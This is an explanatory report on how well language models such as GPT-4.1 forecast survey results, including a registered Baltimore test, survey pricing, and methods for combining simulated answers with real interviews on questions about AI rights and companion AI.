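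Part of the explanation is probably that each simulated respondent gives the most likely answer for someone with its profile. Suppose that every resident has a 16% chance of fearing deportation. The most likely answer is always "no", so a simulation that always picks it would show nobody afraid. The question would still correctly rank near the bottom of the list, but the simulation would miss the minority who are afraid. The simulated answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for real ones. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, report the same combination for Singapore, where simulated samples gave moderately accurate averages but understated how much opinions vary.

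The format of the questions partly explains even GPT-4.1's limited success at ranking them by variance. Answers can't vary much when the average is close to either end of the scale, and the number of options matters too. Among the 12 questions with a five-point scale, the correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.03. It rose to 0.66 when Bafna and colleagues divided each variance by the largest value possible for that average, m(1 − m), where m is the average. So GPT-4.1 could partly predict how divided people are for a given average, but it could not pick out the most divisive of several questions in the same format, which is what a survey designer choosing among similar questions about AI rights would need.

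### The nine wholly new questions

Bafna and colleagues repeated their tests without the ten revived questions from 2024, which left nine entirely new questions and three with a new response scale. The correlation rose from 0.71 to 0.80 for average answers, from 0.88 to 0.92 for city and county, and from 0.57 to 0.75 for employment, but fell from 0.68 to 0.58 for race.

Their published averages make it possible to test the nine alone, which they did not do. The table compares the forecasts with a guess of 0.5, the middle of the scale, for every question.

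| Questions | Average error, GPT-4.1 | Average error, guessing 0.5 | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine wholly new | 0.05 | 0.13 | about 20 |
| Three with a new scale | 0.09 | 0.29 | about 5 |
| Ten revived | 0.17 | 0.19 | about 3 |

GPT-4.1 did best on the entirely new questions, where its rank correlation for average answers was above 0.9. It barely beat the guess on the revived ones. This is good evidence that the model wasn't recalling the 2024 results, because if it had memorized them, it should have done best on the questions they covered.

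These results don't show that new questions are easier to predict. There were only nine, four about neighborhood businesses and three about how people open their windows. The profiles also contained a lot of helpful information, including each person's views of their neighborhood. Several of the revived questions depend on people's own plans and habits, such as where they would move.

One of the ten forecasts was for whether any windows had been open in the past 24 hours. The 2025 survey had asked the same question, and each simulated respondent just repeated the answer in its profile. This gave a forecast of 64% with open windows, but the 2026 survey found 38%. Copying had worked almost perfectly for the six transport questions, because trouble with transport changes slowly. Open windows may depend on the weather on the day of the interview, which nobody could have known in July.

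### Missing fears and too much knowledge

For fear of deportation, the most politically charged question in the set, the forecast average was 0.02, which means that almost every simulated respondent gave the lowest answer. The real average was 0.16, so at least 16% of residents must have given a higher answer, and more if some chose answers in the middle of the scale. GPT-4.1 ranked the question roughly correctly, so a designer interested only in the ranking would have noticed nothing wrong, but a city official deciding whether residents needed legal advice would have concluded that almost no one feared deportation.

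The age of the model may have contributed. This version of GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the profiles from later that year, so neither contained any news from 2026. The forecasts were also wrong about how fear differed between groups. The gap between Black and White residents was small, but in the opposite direction from the forecast. GPT-4.1 predicted almost no difference by ideology, but conservatives in the survey were less fearful by a quarter of a standard deviation.

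The simulated respondents' answers also reflected knowledge that real residents lacked. Survey respondents said which of 11 neighborhoods they would seriously consider living in, which they would never consider, and which they knew nothing about. GPT-4.1 ranked the neighborhoods well by how many people would consider them (correlation 0.90), but the correlation was −0.36 for the share who knew nothing about them. It forecast that 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighborhood called Homeland, but the real figure was 56%.

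A language model was trained on text about Homeland, and prompting it to answer as a particular resident doesn't remove that information. The same problem could badly distort forecasts about AI. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 38% of Americans were not sure whether sentient AIs exist. A simulation in which nearly everyone has a view would greatly understate "not sure", the second most common answer, and inflate the others.

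### A bug that changed a verdict

In the analysis as registered, the correlation for the gap between full-time workers and the unemployed was 0.43 (p = 0.026). It failed because the plan required significance at the 1% level rather than the usual 5%. After Bafna and colleagues fixed the error in their parsing code, the correlation was 0.57 (p = 0.003) and it passed.

The code had discarded valid replies to four questions. On the two about moving, it discarded replies that named the respondent's own city or county. On the other two, about vacant lots and trust in Johns Hopkins, it failed to recognize some of the answer labels. These losses distort a forecast because they are not random. If the code drops everyone who wants to stay in the city, the remaining simulated residents seem more eager to leave than the full group was.

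Registration didn't prevent this bug, but it left a dated copy of the forecasts containing it, so readers can see both results and know which came first. Without that copy, the paper could have reported only 0.57, and even an honest correction would have been open to doubt, because researchers look harder for mistakes after a disappointing result than after a good one. The correction used only the stored replies and made the result for ideology much worse, which is some reassurance that nobody chose it for its effect on the scores.

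I think 0.57 is the better estimate of what GPT-4.1 can do, though its registered forecast scored 0.43. The difference matters less than it would seem from the two verdicts, because with only 21 questions, the 95% interval around 0.57 runs from 0.23 to 0.78, which includes 0.43.

### Forecasts of experiments

Pfänder's Silicon Sample Benchmark (2026) applies the same idea to an experiment, collecting predictions of a megastudy's results before they come out. The megastudy is probably one on trust in climate scientists. That study's plan, *Preregistration* (2026), is on Pfänder's website and is dated 15 April 2026, before data collection began.

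The researchers chose 20 interventions from 107 that others had proposed. One is a news article about how accurate old climate models were, another is a quiz that matches people to a type of climate scientist, and three are conversations with chatbots. Each participant gets one of the 20 or a control text about neckties, baseball or dancing. Participants then rate climate scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness on twelve sliders from 0 to 100, and the average is the main outcome. A week later, the researchers will again question the control group and the groups that received the five most successful interventions.

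A forecaster therefore has to predict 20 effects, many of which may be close to zero, and such forecasts could be hard to score. To demonstrate the analysis in the plan, the researchers ran it on random data in which no intervention had any effect. Noise alone produced estimated effects ranging from −0.36 to +0.57 points. If the real effects are similarly small, even a perfect forecast could get a low rank correlation, so the benchmark will need a noise ceiling. The plan was written before the data were collected, so it doesn't report how many forecasts the benchmark received or how accurate they were.

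Project Silicon is a larger, unfinished effort. Wu's *Call for Participants* asks researchers in economics and operations management to share the materials for behavioral experiments that they will complete by January 2027. The project team simulates each experiment with all the leading models and compares the results with those from people. The journal *Management Science* is involved through its registered-report format, in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the results are in. According to Leider's *Project Silicon*, the goal is to find out whether models are useful for testing new experimental designs in advance. Because the experiments are unpublished, the models cannot recall their results. To count as a registered prospective test, the project would also have to finalize each simulation before the matching experiment begins.

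Other studies register a simulation after the human data exist. In *Synthetic Experiments for Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Camuffo (2026) committed to a method before generating any simulated data, but the simulation replicates a trial already run with people. Registration limits how far the researchers can adjust their method later, but they could have known the trial's results when they chose it.

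The strongest recent results come from another study that only partly fits this topic. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economics studies and asked for the size of each effect. All the results became public after the models' training cutoffs, and the models had no web access. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, and half of the forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the measured effect. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for forecasting no effect and 0.035 for forecasting the average effect in the other papers.

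The models in that study also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. Their 80% ranges contained about 80% of the results, and forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. The models also overestimated effects much less than GPT-4 did in Ashokkumar and colleagues' survey experiments, where it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. For three recent models, the real effects were on average 86% to 90% as large as the forecasts implied. The studies and prompts differed, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone.

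Vivalt made these forecasts after the results were out, which leaves more room for choices than in Baltimore. The project began with 14,103 possible questions and kept 1,459, dropping the others mostly because the papers did not report a clear match. Reviewers judged the matches without seeing the forecasts, which was a sensible precaution. But the sample contains only effects that the papers reported, which may be easier to predict than unreported ones.

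### From windows and shops to AI rights

No one seems to have published a registered language-model forecast of public opinion on AI rights, companion AI or liability for AI agents. One may already exist, because registries let researchers keep a plan private for a time. Until one is published, the Baltimore results have to serve as a substitute, though they are a poor one in several ways.

None of the 22 questions requires a moral judgment. The questions about fear of deportation and trust in a university come closest, and the forecast for the deportation question was badly wrong. GPT-4.1's ranking was more accurate for the nine questions that Bafna and colleagues classify as behavior and experience than for the 13 they classify as attitudes (0.85 against 0.63). With so few questions, that difference could be due to chance, but questions on AI ethics would all be about attitudes, where the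 ranking was less accurate.

The simulated residents also had an advantage that is hard to reproduce for questions about AI. A forecast of how someone feels about local shops could draw on that person's answers about the same streets a year earlier, but most general surveys contain nothing comparable about AI. Answers to a related AI question don't always help much either, since far more people want sentient AIs to be respected than want them to have legal rights.

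The finding most likely to carry over is that the ranking of items by support is easier to forecast than the level of support for each. The Metaculus forecasts for the 2021 AIMS survey showed the same pattern. A model like GPT-4.1 might therefore be useful for guessing which of ten proposals about companion AI will be most popular, but the Baltimore results don't suggest that it could predict which of them have majority support.

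Even ranking the questions may be harder when they are about AI. In Baltimore, the questions ranged from one where almost everyone gave the lowest answer to one where almost everyone gave the highest. Ten proposals about companion AI could all have between 40% and 60% support, and forecasting errors that hardly mattered in Baltimore would then put the proposals in the wrong order. Bafna and colleagues warn that similar questions may be harder to rank.

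For some purposes, a rough ranking is enough. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes an approach called "simulate-then-validate", in which researchers use simulations only to decide which ideas to test on people. A wrong forecast then wastes some space on a questionnaire or leads researchers to omit a worthwhile question, but they never publish it as a finding about public opinion.

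The AIMS survey would suit a direct test because its 86 questions would give simulated respondents a detailed set of views on AI. A researcher could base these respondents on people who answered in November 2026 and register forecasts for questions that AIMS has never asked, such as whether a company may shut down a popular AI companion. The forecasts could then be compared with real answers from the next wave. The main forecast should come from a current model, because GPT-4.1 was already 15 months old when Bafna and colleagues registered its forecasts. Besides simulating respondents, the researcher should ask the model directly what share of people will choose each answer. "Not sure" should be scored as a separate answer, because Baltimore's simulated residents differed most from real ones on it.

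## What ground truth costs and how far models can reduce it

Interviewing 1,000 Americans for 15 minutes costs about $4,000 on Prolific and $43,250 on the Understanding America Study, a panel at the University of Southern California. Anyone who registers forecasts of opinion on AI ethics has to buy interviews at prices like these to test them, so it matters how many interviews a good forecast could save.

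### What interviews cost

The Understanding America Study is a *probability panel*, meaning its staff invite people at randomly chosen addresses instead of waiting for volunteers. They also provide tablets to people who need them. According to the Center for Economic and Social Research's *Understanding America Study* (2024), the price is $3 per minute for each of the first 500 respondents and $2.50 per minute for each one after that, plus $2,000 for delivering the data. Results can arrive within a month.

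Prolific is an *opt-in* service, meaning it relies on volunteers. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends paying them at least $12 an hour. The company adds a fee of one-third for universities and nonprofits and about 43% for businesses.

Researchers with only a few questions can buy space on an *omnibus*, a questionnaire that several clients share. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, charges $1,000 for each of the first five questions, $850 for each of the next five and $750 after that. Prices start at $1,000 a question on Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel*. RAND's *Omnibus Surveys FAQ* gives a price of $2,000 for adults, and YouGov's *US Omnibus Surveys* gives $500 plus a $300 entry fee. Ten simple questions would cost:

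| Omnibus | Type of panel | Adults | Price | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | Probability | 1,000 | $9,250 | About a week |
| Ipsos | Probability | 1,000 | From $10,000 | Monday, for questions sent by Thursday |
| RAND | Probability | 2,000 | $20,000 | Five to seven weeks after a survey that runs about twice a year |
| YouGov | Opt-in | 1,000 | $5,300 | Next business day |

The price also depends on how the survey provider counts questions. NORC counts up to four statements rated on the same scale as one question, YouGov counts up to three as one, and RAND counts each statement separately. Twelve agree/disagree statements like those in AIMS would cost $3,000 at NORC, $2,300 at YouGov and $24,000 at RAND, though RAND's price covers twice as many people as NORC's. Grouping statements this way lowers the price of agree/disagree questions, the format most prone to people's habit of agreeing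 with whatever they read.

Some researchers can pay much less. CSSI, a social science center at the University of Iowa, sells questions on a survey of about 1,000 US adults for $225 each. The National Science Foundation funds a program through which NORC runs social scientists' experiments on its probability panel. Researchers have to win a place with a proposal. A vignette experiment on who pays for an AI agent's mistakes would suit the program well.

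### What a probability panel buys

In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center (2023) gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults from three probability panels and three opt-in services. It compared their answers with government data on 28 subjects, including voting, health and work. It found that the opt-in samples' average error was twice that of the probability panels.

Such comparisons work only for facts that a government records. No official figure exists for what Americans think about AI rights, so a probability panel's advantage on that subject has to be inferred from its advantage on others.

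Dutwin (2025), who heads NORC's panel and so has a stake in the matter, writes that opt-in samples are often close on national figures but less stable for groups, particularly Hispanic adults and people under 30. That instability would weaken any test of group forecasts, and people under 30 are especially important for questions about companion AI.

A weakness of probability panels is that most people invited to join never do. In Pew's February 2026 survey on AI, 87% of the panel members it approached took part. But Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, put the response rate at 3% after counting everyone who had refused to join or had since left. Pew offered each respondent between $5 and $15, so these payments alone would total $26,000 to $77,000 for 5,119 people.

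Random invitations can't correct for a difference between the people who join and the people who don't. Verasight cites an analysis by Enns and Rothschild of 355 surveys of likely voters before the 2020 US election. The probability samples had a larger average error than the other samples, and all 81 overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote. Verasight benefits from this argument, and election polls, unlike a survey on AI rights, also depend on guessing who will vote. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a probability panel as error-free.

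In a test on AI ethics, the cheaper sample can introduce an error as large as the forecaster's. Prolific and the usual AIMS sample differed by nine points on banning sentient AI, which is about as large as the best models' typical error on a one-off question.

### Small groups, other languages and other countries

Surveying groups that are hard to find costs more per answer. NORC charges at least $10,000 to ask Asian American and Pacific Islander adults up to five questions, twice its price for the general public, and a NORC (2023) flyer lists a wait of five weeks, compared with one for the general public. Part of the extra cost presumably comes from offering the survey in several languages. NORC's *Amplify Monthly Survey March 2026* (2026) describes a questionnaire in English, Mandarin, Cantonese, Vietnamese and Korean.

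Parents and teenagers, whose views matter for rules on companion AI, are also expensive to survey. A five-minute survey of 1,000 parents of school-age children costs $23,875, according to RAND's *American Parents Panel Pricing*, about 50% more than the Understanding America Study would charge for 1,000 adults. RAND's omnibus survey for people aged 12 to 21 costs $3 per answer, compared with $1 for adults, and excludes questions about self-harm and mental health. Asking teenagers whether a companion app should tell parents about a user's suicidal thoughts would therefore require a separate survey and might require extra parental consent.

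Translating a survey adds the cost of extra interviews and skilled labor. On one of its price lists, the polling firm SSRS charges $100 per question for 25 additional interviews in Spanish, or $4 an answer. Rothschild and colleagues recommend having bilingual experts review the translation, comparing it with translations that researchers have already approved, and sometimes translating the text back into the original language as a check. A question on a novel issue has no approved translation to compare with. The translator also has to find a word for an AI "agent" that respondents won't take to mean a salesperson or a police officer.

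A study of several countries needs a full sample in each, because interviews in one country do not reduce the sampling error in another. It also pays the fixed charges again in each country. In Britain, YouGov has listed a separate £200 entry fee and £350 per question for 1,000 people over 50.

Language models are unlikely to save much of this money. Rothschild and colleagues expect simulated answers to be least accurate for the populations that cost most to reach. Bang and colleagues' results for Africa and Latin America support this expectation.

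### A budget for six groups

Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of each of six groups would make the owner pay for an AI agent's mistake, with a margin of five points at 95% confidence. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

The two 0.5s stand for an evenly split group, the case that needs the most people. Six groups need 2,304 people, and a 15-minute survey of that size would cost about $92,000 on the Understanding America Study or $9,200 on Prolific. The same study in five countries would need 11,520 people.

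These figures assume a simple random sample, so a real survey needs more people. NORC reports a design effect of 1.81 for one of its omnibus surveys. With the same design effect, each group would need 695 people instead of 384. The total would be about 4,170, and the price on the Understanding America Study would rise to about $162,000.

Unequal group sizes also increase the total sample needed. To reach 384 people in a group that makes up 8% of adults, a researcher needs a national sample of 4,800 or has to recruit extra members of that group. Comparisons between groups are less precise than the results for each group. With 384 people in each of two groups, the margin of error for the difference between them is about seven percentage points.

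Testing a forecaster takes far fewer people per group, because the researcher averages over many questions and can subtract the expected sampling error. An omnibus survey of 1,000 people with six equal groups has about 167 people in each, so a single group result has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points, which is too wide for the regulator. But on a question as divisive as the invented one about an agent that hires a second agent, sampling would add only about 0.004 to the squared error of a group forecast, a fifth of forecast A's error in that example.

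### Buying more questions

Adding questions is the main way to improve a test, and questions usually cost least when they share one survey, because each new survey has start-up costs for programming, recruiting and weighting. In NORC's surveys of voters around the 2026 election, the first three questions cost $2,750 each, the next seven $1,000 each and any further questions $750 each. Twenty questions on one survey would cost $22,750, while five questions on each of four surveys would cost $41,000.

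Adding respondents is a poor use of the same money. NORC gives a discount of only 3% for doubling the sample, so the bill almost doubles. YouGov charges only 50% more for 2,000 people than for 1,000, but the second thousand would barely improve the test.

Tests on novel issues also need new questions each time. Once the results are public, later forecasters can copy them, and developers may include them in the next model's training data. Keeping the results private delays this. RAND gives its clients exclusive access for a year, and the Center for Economic and Social Research sometimes agrees to an embargo. But the researchers who ran the survey have already seen the results, so the questions are no longer new to them.

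The remedy is to collect as many forecasts as possible before the fieldwork. Once a researcher has paid $500 or $1,000 for a question, it costs very little to add forecasts from several language models, a frequency matcher and a group of volunteers. After the test, the answers still show how well each method does on AI questions, and they give forecasts for the next survey a baseline to beat.

### Averaging a forecast with interviews

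A researcher who has both a forecast and some interviews can combine them:

estimate = (n × survey share + w × forecast share) / (n + w)

Here n is the number of randomly chosen respondents, and w is the number of people the forecast counts as. The best value of w is r, the number of respondents the forecast is worth. Bang and colleagues prove that the estimate is then as accurate, on average, as a survey of n + r people, provided the interviews are independent of the forecast.

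Suppose 40% of 100 respondents would make the owner pay, and a model had predicted 30%. If the model's forecast is as informative as 25 more respondents, the combined estimate is (100 × 40 + 25 × 30) / 125, or 38%. On a question that splits 60 to 40, adding the forecast reduces the typical error from 4.9 points to 4.4.

The forecast saves 25 interviews, however large the survey is. Interviewing 975 people instead of 1,000 would save about $940 of the $43,250 for the Understanding America Study, and $100 on Prolific. The forecast is much more valuable when there are few interviews. For a group with only 25 respondents, a forecast worth 25 interviews with its members would double the effective sample.

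A researcher has to estimate r from past surveys, which mostly cover familiar subjects. The best model was worth 75 respondents on recurring poll questions but 28 on one-off questions. It could be worth even fewer on novel AI issues, where nobody has measured it. The Metaculus forecasts for the 2021 AIMS survey were worth only about five respondents. The table shows how many respondents the combined estimate would be worth with 100 interviews.

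| Weight given to the forecast | If its true worth is 25 | If its true worth is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 125 | 69 |
| 10 | 116 | 101 |
| 0 (interviews only) | 100 | 100 |

A researcher who gives the forecast a weight of 25 when its true worth is 5 would do better to ignore it. A weight of 10 is more sensible for a novel issue because it loses little if the forecast is good and does no harm if it is bad.

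Mistakes of this size seem to be rare on existing surveys. Adding a forecast always improves on interviews alone if its weight is at most twice its true worth. Bang and colleagues estimated r for each of sixteen models on one set of surveys and applied it to another, in 128 combinations. The estimates ranged from 7% of the true worth to about twice it, and adding the forecast to 5, 20 or 100 interviews helped every time. But none of those surveys was about a novel issue.

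A combined estimate cannot serve as ground truth for the forecast that went into it. In the example, averaging moves the result from 40% to 38%, so the forecast of 30% would appear to miss by eight points instead of ten. The method reduces the number of interviews needed to estimate public opinion, but testing a model still requires a result based on interviews alone.

### Why real answers help more than extra models

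Because models share most of their errors, extra models save almost no interviews. On the 961 older questions, all sixteen together were worth 25 respondents, compared with 23 for Claude Fable 5.2 alone. Bang and colleagues then tried giving Fable 5.2 real results from the same survey, using 246 questions from the weekly US poll:

| What Fable 5.2 was combined with | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
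| Nothing | 31 |
| Twelve other models | 33 |
| Real results for three other questions | 38 |
| Real results for ten other questions | 45 |
| Real results for half the survey | 50 |

Adding three real survey results improved the forecasts as much as about 7 more respondents would, and adding half the survey's results improved them as much as 19 more would. Adding twelve more models was equivalent to 1.5 more respondents. Real results help because a model tends to make similar errors on related questions, so a real answer to one of them reveals the error.

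Bang and colleagues compare the two approaches with two formulas. If two errors are equal in size and have correlation ρ, averaging two models multiplies the worth of one by 2/(1 + ρ), while correcting a forecast with a known answer to a related question multiplies the forecast's worth by 1/(2(1 − ρ)). When ρ is 0.8, the first factor is 1.1 and the second is 2.5. When ρ is below 0.5, the correction makes the forecast worse, so the questions have to be closely related.

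The gain is largest for groups. Suppose a model predicts that 35% of all adults and 30% of Gen Z would make the owner pay, and a survey finds that 45% of all adults would. The model was ten points too low for all adults and is probably about ten points too low for Gen Z, so a better forecast for Gen Z is 40%. Across twenty groups, Fable 5.2's forecasts were as accurate as surveying 27 members of the group before this correction, and 116 after it. Giving the model the overall result in its prompt raised that number to 163.

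This could help the regulator surveying six groups. Bang and colleagues combined that forecast with answers from 25 real members of each group and got an estimate worth 186 real members. If the forecast combined equally well with answers from the 167 members of each group in an omnibus survey of 1,000, the estimate would be worth about 330, not far below the target of 384 for each group. The regulator could then manage with 1,000 interviews instead of 2,304.

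That calculation rests on political polls, where models have learned a lot about how Democrats differ from Republicans or young people from old. A model may have learned much less about how groups differ on companion AI, and the overall result would not supply that information. When Bang and colleagues repeated their test on two later weekly reports, real results from the rest of the survey multiplied the models' worth by 1.5 to 2.5, but by only 1.0 to 1.7 on the 53 questions that had not appeared before.

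The clues also have to come from the same survey to help much. On 206 of the weekly questions, Fable 5.2 was worth 30 respondents with no clues, 31 with other pollsters' results from that week, 33 with the same poll's results from the week before, and 54 with results from the other half of the survey. Last year's AIMS results will therefore probably help less than fresh answers to the same items.

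Using fresh answers changes the timing of a registered test, because the model needs some results before it forecasts. The test could still be fair if someone outside the project held back the answers to the target questions until the forecasts were public.

Asking people the question itself remains better than giving the model answers to other questions. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, Bang and colleagues compared asking 50 people every question with asking 100 people half the questions and predicting the rest. With Fable 5.2's help, the first plan was as accurate as interviewing 81 people per question, and the second was as accurate as interviewing 72. If a questionnaire has no room for every question, the researchers suggest keeping ones that cover different subjects. For five of six models, choosing ten questions this way reduced the squared error on the omitted questions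 by 10% to 24% compared with choosing ten at random.

### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

An average of a forecast and a survey still contains part of the forecast's error. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes that error on average. Rothschild and colleagues recommend it for measuring uncertainty in studies that mix real and simulated answers. Broska and colleagues call such a study a *mixed subjects design*, and Krsteski and colleagues (2026) call the correction *rectification*.

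The researcher starts with profiles of many people who represent the population and has a model predict each person's answer. A random sample from the same population then takes the survey, and the researcher compares their real answers with the model's predictions for those same people:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among those interviewed

Suppose a model predicts that 70% of 10,000 people find companion AI acceptable. A researcher then interviews 300 people. The model predicted 68% acceptance among them, but the interviews find only 55%. Subtracting this 13-point overestimate from the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 57%. That is two points higher than the survey's own figure because the 300 happened to be people the model expected to be slightly less accepting than average.

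The estimate is unbiased even if the model is badly wrong, but only under certain conditions:

- The people interviewed must be a random sample of the population that the profiles represent. If they come from Prolific, the correction brings in whatever is unusual about Prolific users.
- The researcher must use the same model and prompt for everyone.
- The model must not have learned from the answers that supply the correction.
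- Every question needs its own interviews, so the method cannot replace them on a question that nobody has asked.

The method saves more interviews when the model predicts differences between individuals well. A later version gives the predictions less weight when they are poor. With a very large number of profiles, its estimate from n interviews is as precise as a survey of n / (1 − ρ²) people, where ρ is now the correlation between predicted and real answers. For 300 interviews, a correlation of 0.2 gives the precision of 313 interviews, 0.4 gives 357, and 0.6 gives 469.

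A correlation of about 0.4 may be realistic for a new question. On such questions, Kim and Lee's system could tell a person who agreed from one who disagreed 73% of the time, which corresponds to roughly that correlation if its scores for the two kinds of people follow bell curves of equal width and half of people agree. With that correlation, the regulator would need about 323 people per group instead of 384, or some 1,940 in total, which is about one-sixth fewer.

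With prediction-powered inference, a model that predicts only the overall share doesn't reduce the number of interviews needed. If the model predicts 70% and the survey finds 55%, the corrected estimate is 70 + (55 − 70) = 55%, the same as the survey result. To save interviews, the method needs separate predictions for different people or groups, and language models are weak at these. Averaging is therefore likely to save more interviews in a small survey, while the correction is safer when a decision depends on one question and a hidden bias would do harm.

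### What the survey profession accepts

In their 2026 guidance for the profession, Rothschild and colleagues rate simulated respondents as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. They consider simulated respondents least risky for testing a questionnaire before real people receive it, riskier for filling gaps in real data, and riskiest for replacing real respondents. They also note that online interviews are already fairly cheap, which weakens the financial case for replacement.

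They want researchers to disclose which tasks they gave to AI, how many people answered, and how they checked the results. They avoid the term "synthetic sample" because a simulation does not sample anyone. For new or fast-changing subjects, they consider it especially important to survey real people alongside any simulation, because earlier results may be outdated or may not exist. All three AI issues in this field are new or fast-changing.

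Gallup has a similar policy of not using simulated answers for its published estimates of public opinion, according to Marlar and Ritter in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*. It is testing simulations based on long interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel, partly to measure how quickly accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics. That measurement would help a researcher decide how much weight to give a forecast about AI rights.

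Some objections to simulated opinion would apply even if it were accurate. Rothschild and colleagues ask whether it counts as public opinion at all, since it is only a "model-based approximation of what a person might say". When a pollster asks someone whether a company may shut down a popular AI companion, that person can object to the question or give an unexpected answer. People who are never asked can't do either, even if a model predicts their answers perfectly.

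Polls and forecasts both estimate the views of people who were never contacted, but a poll also lets some people speak for themselves. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults about AI, and random selection gave others a chance to take part. This difference matters to a regulator who wants to justify new refund rules by saying that the public supports them, because a forecast can be evidence of that support but cannot show that anyone was asked. It does not matter to a designer who uses a forecast to choose between two draft questions.
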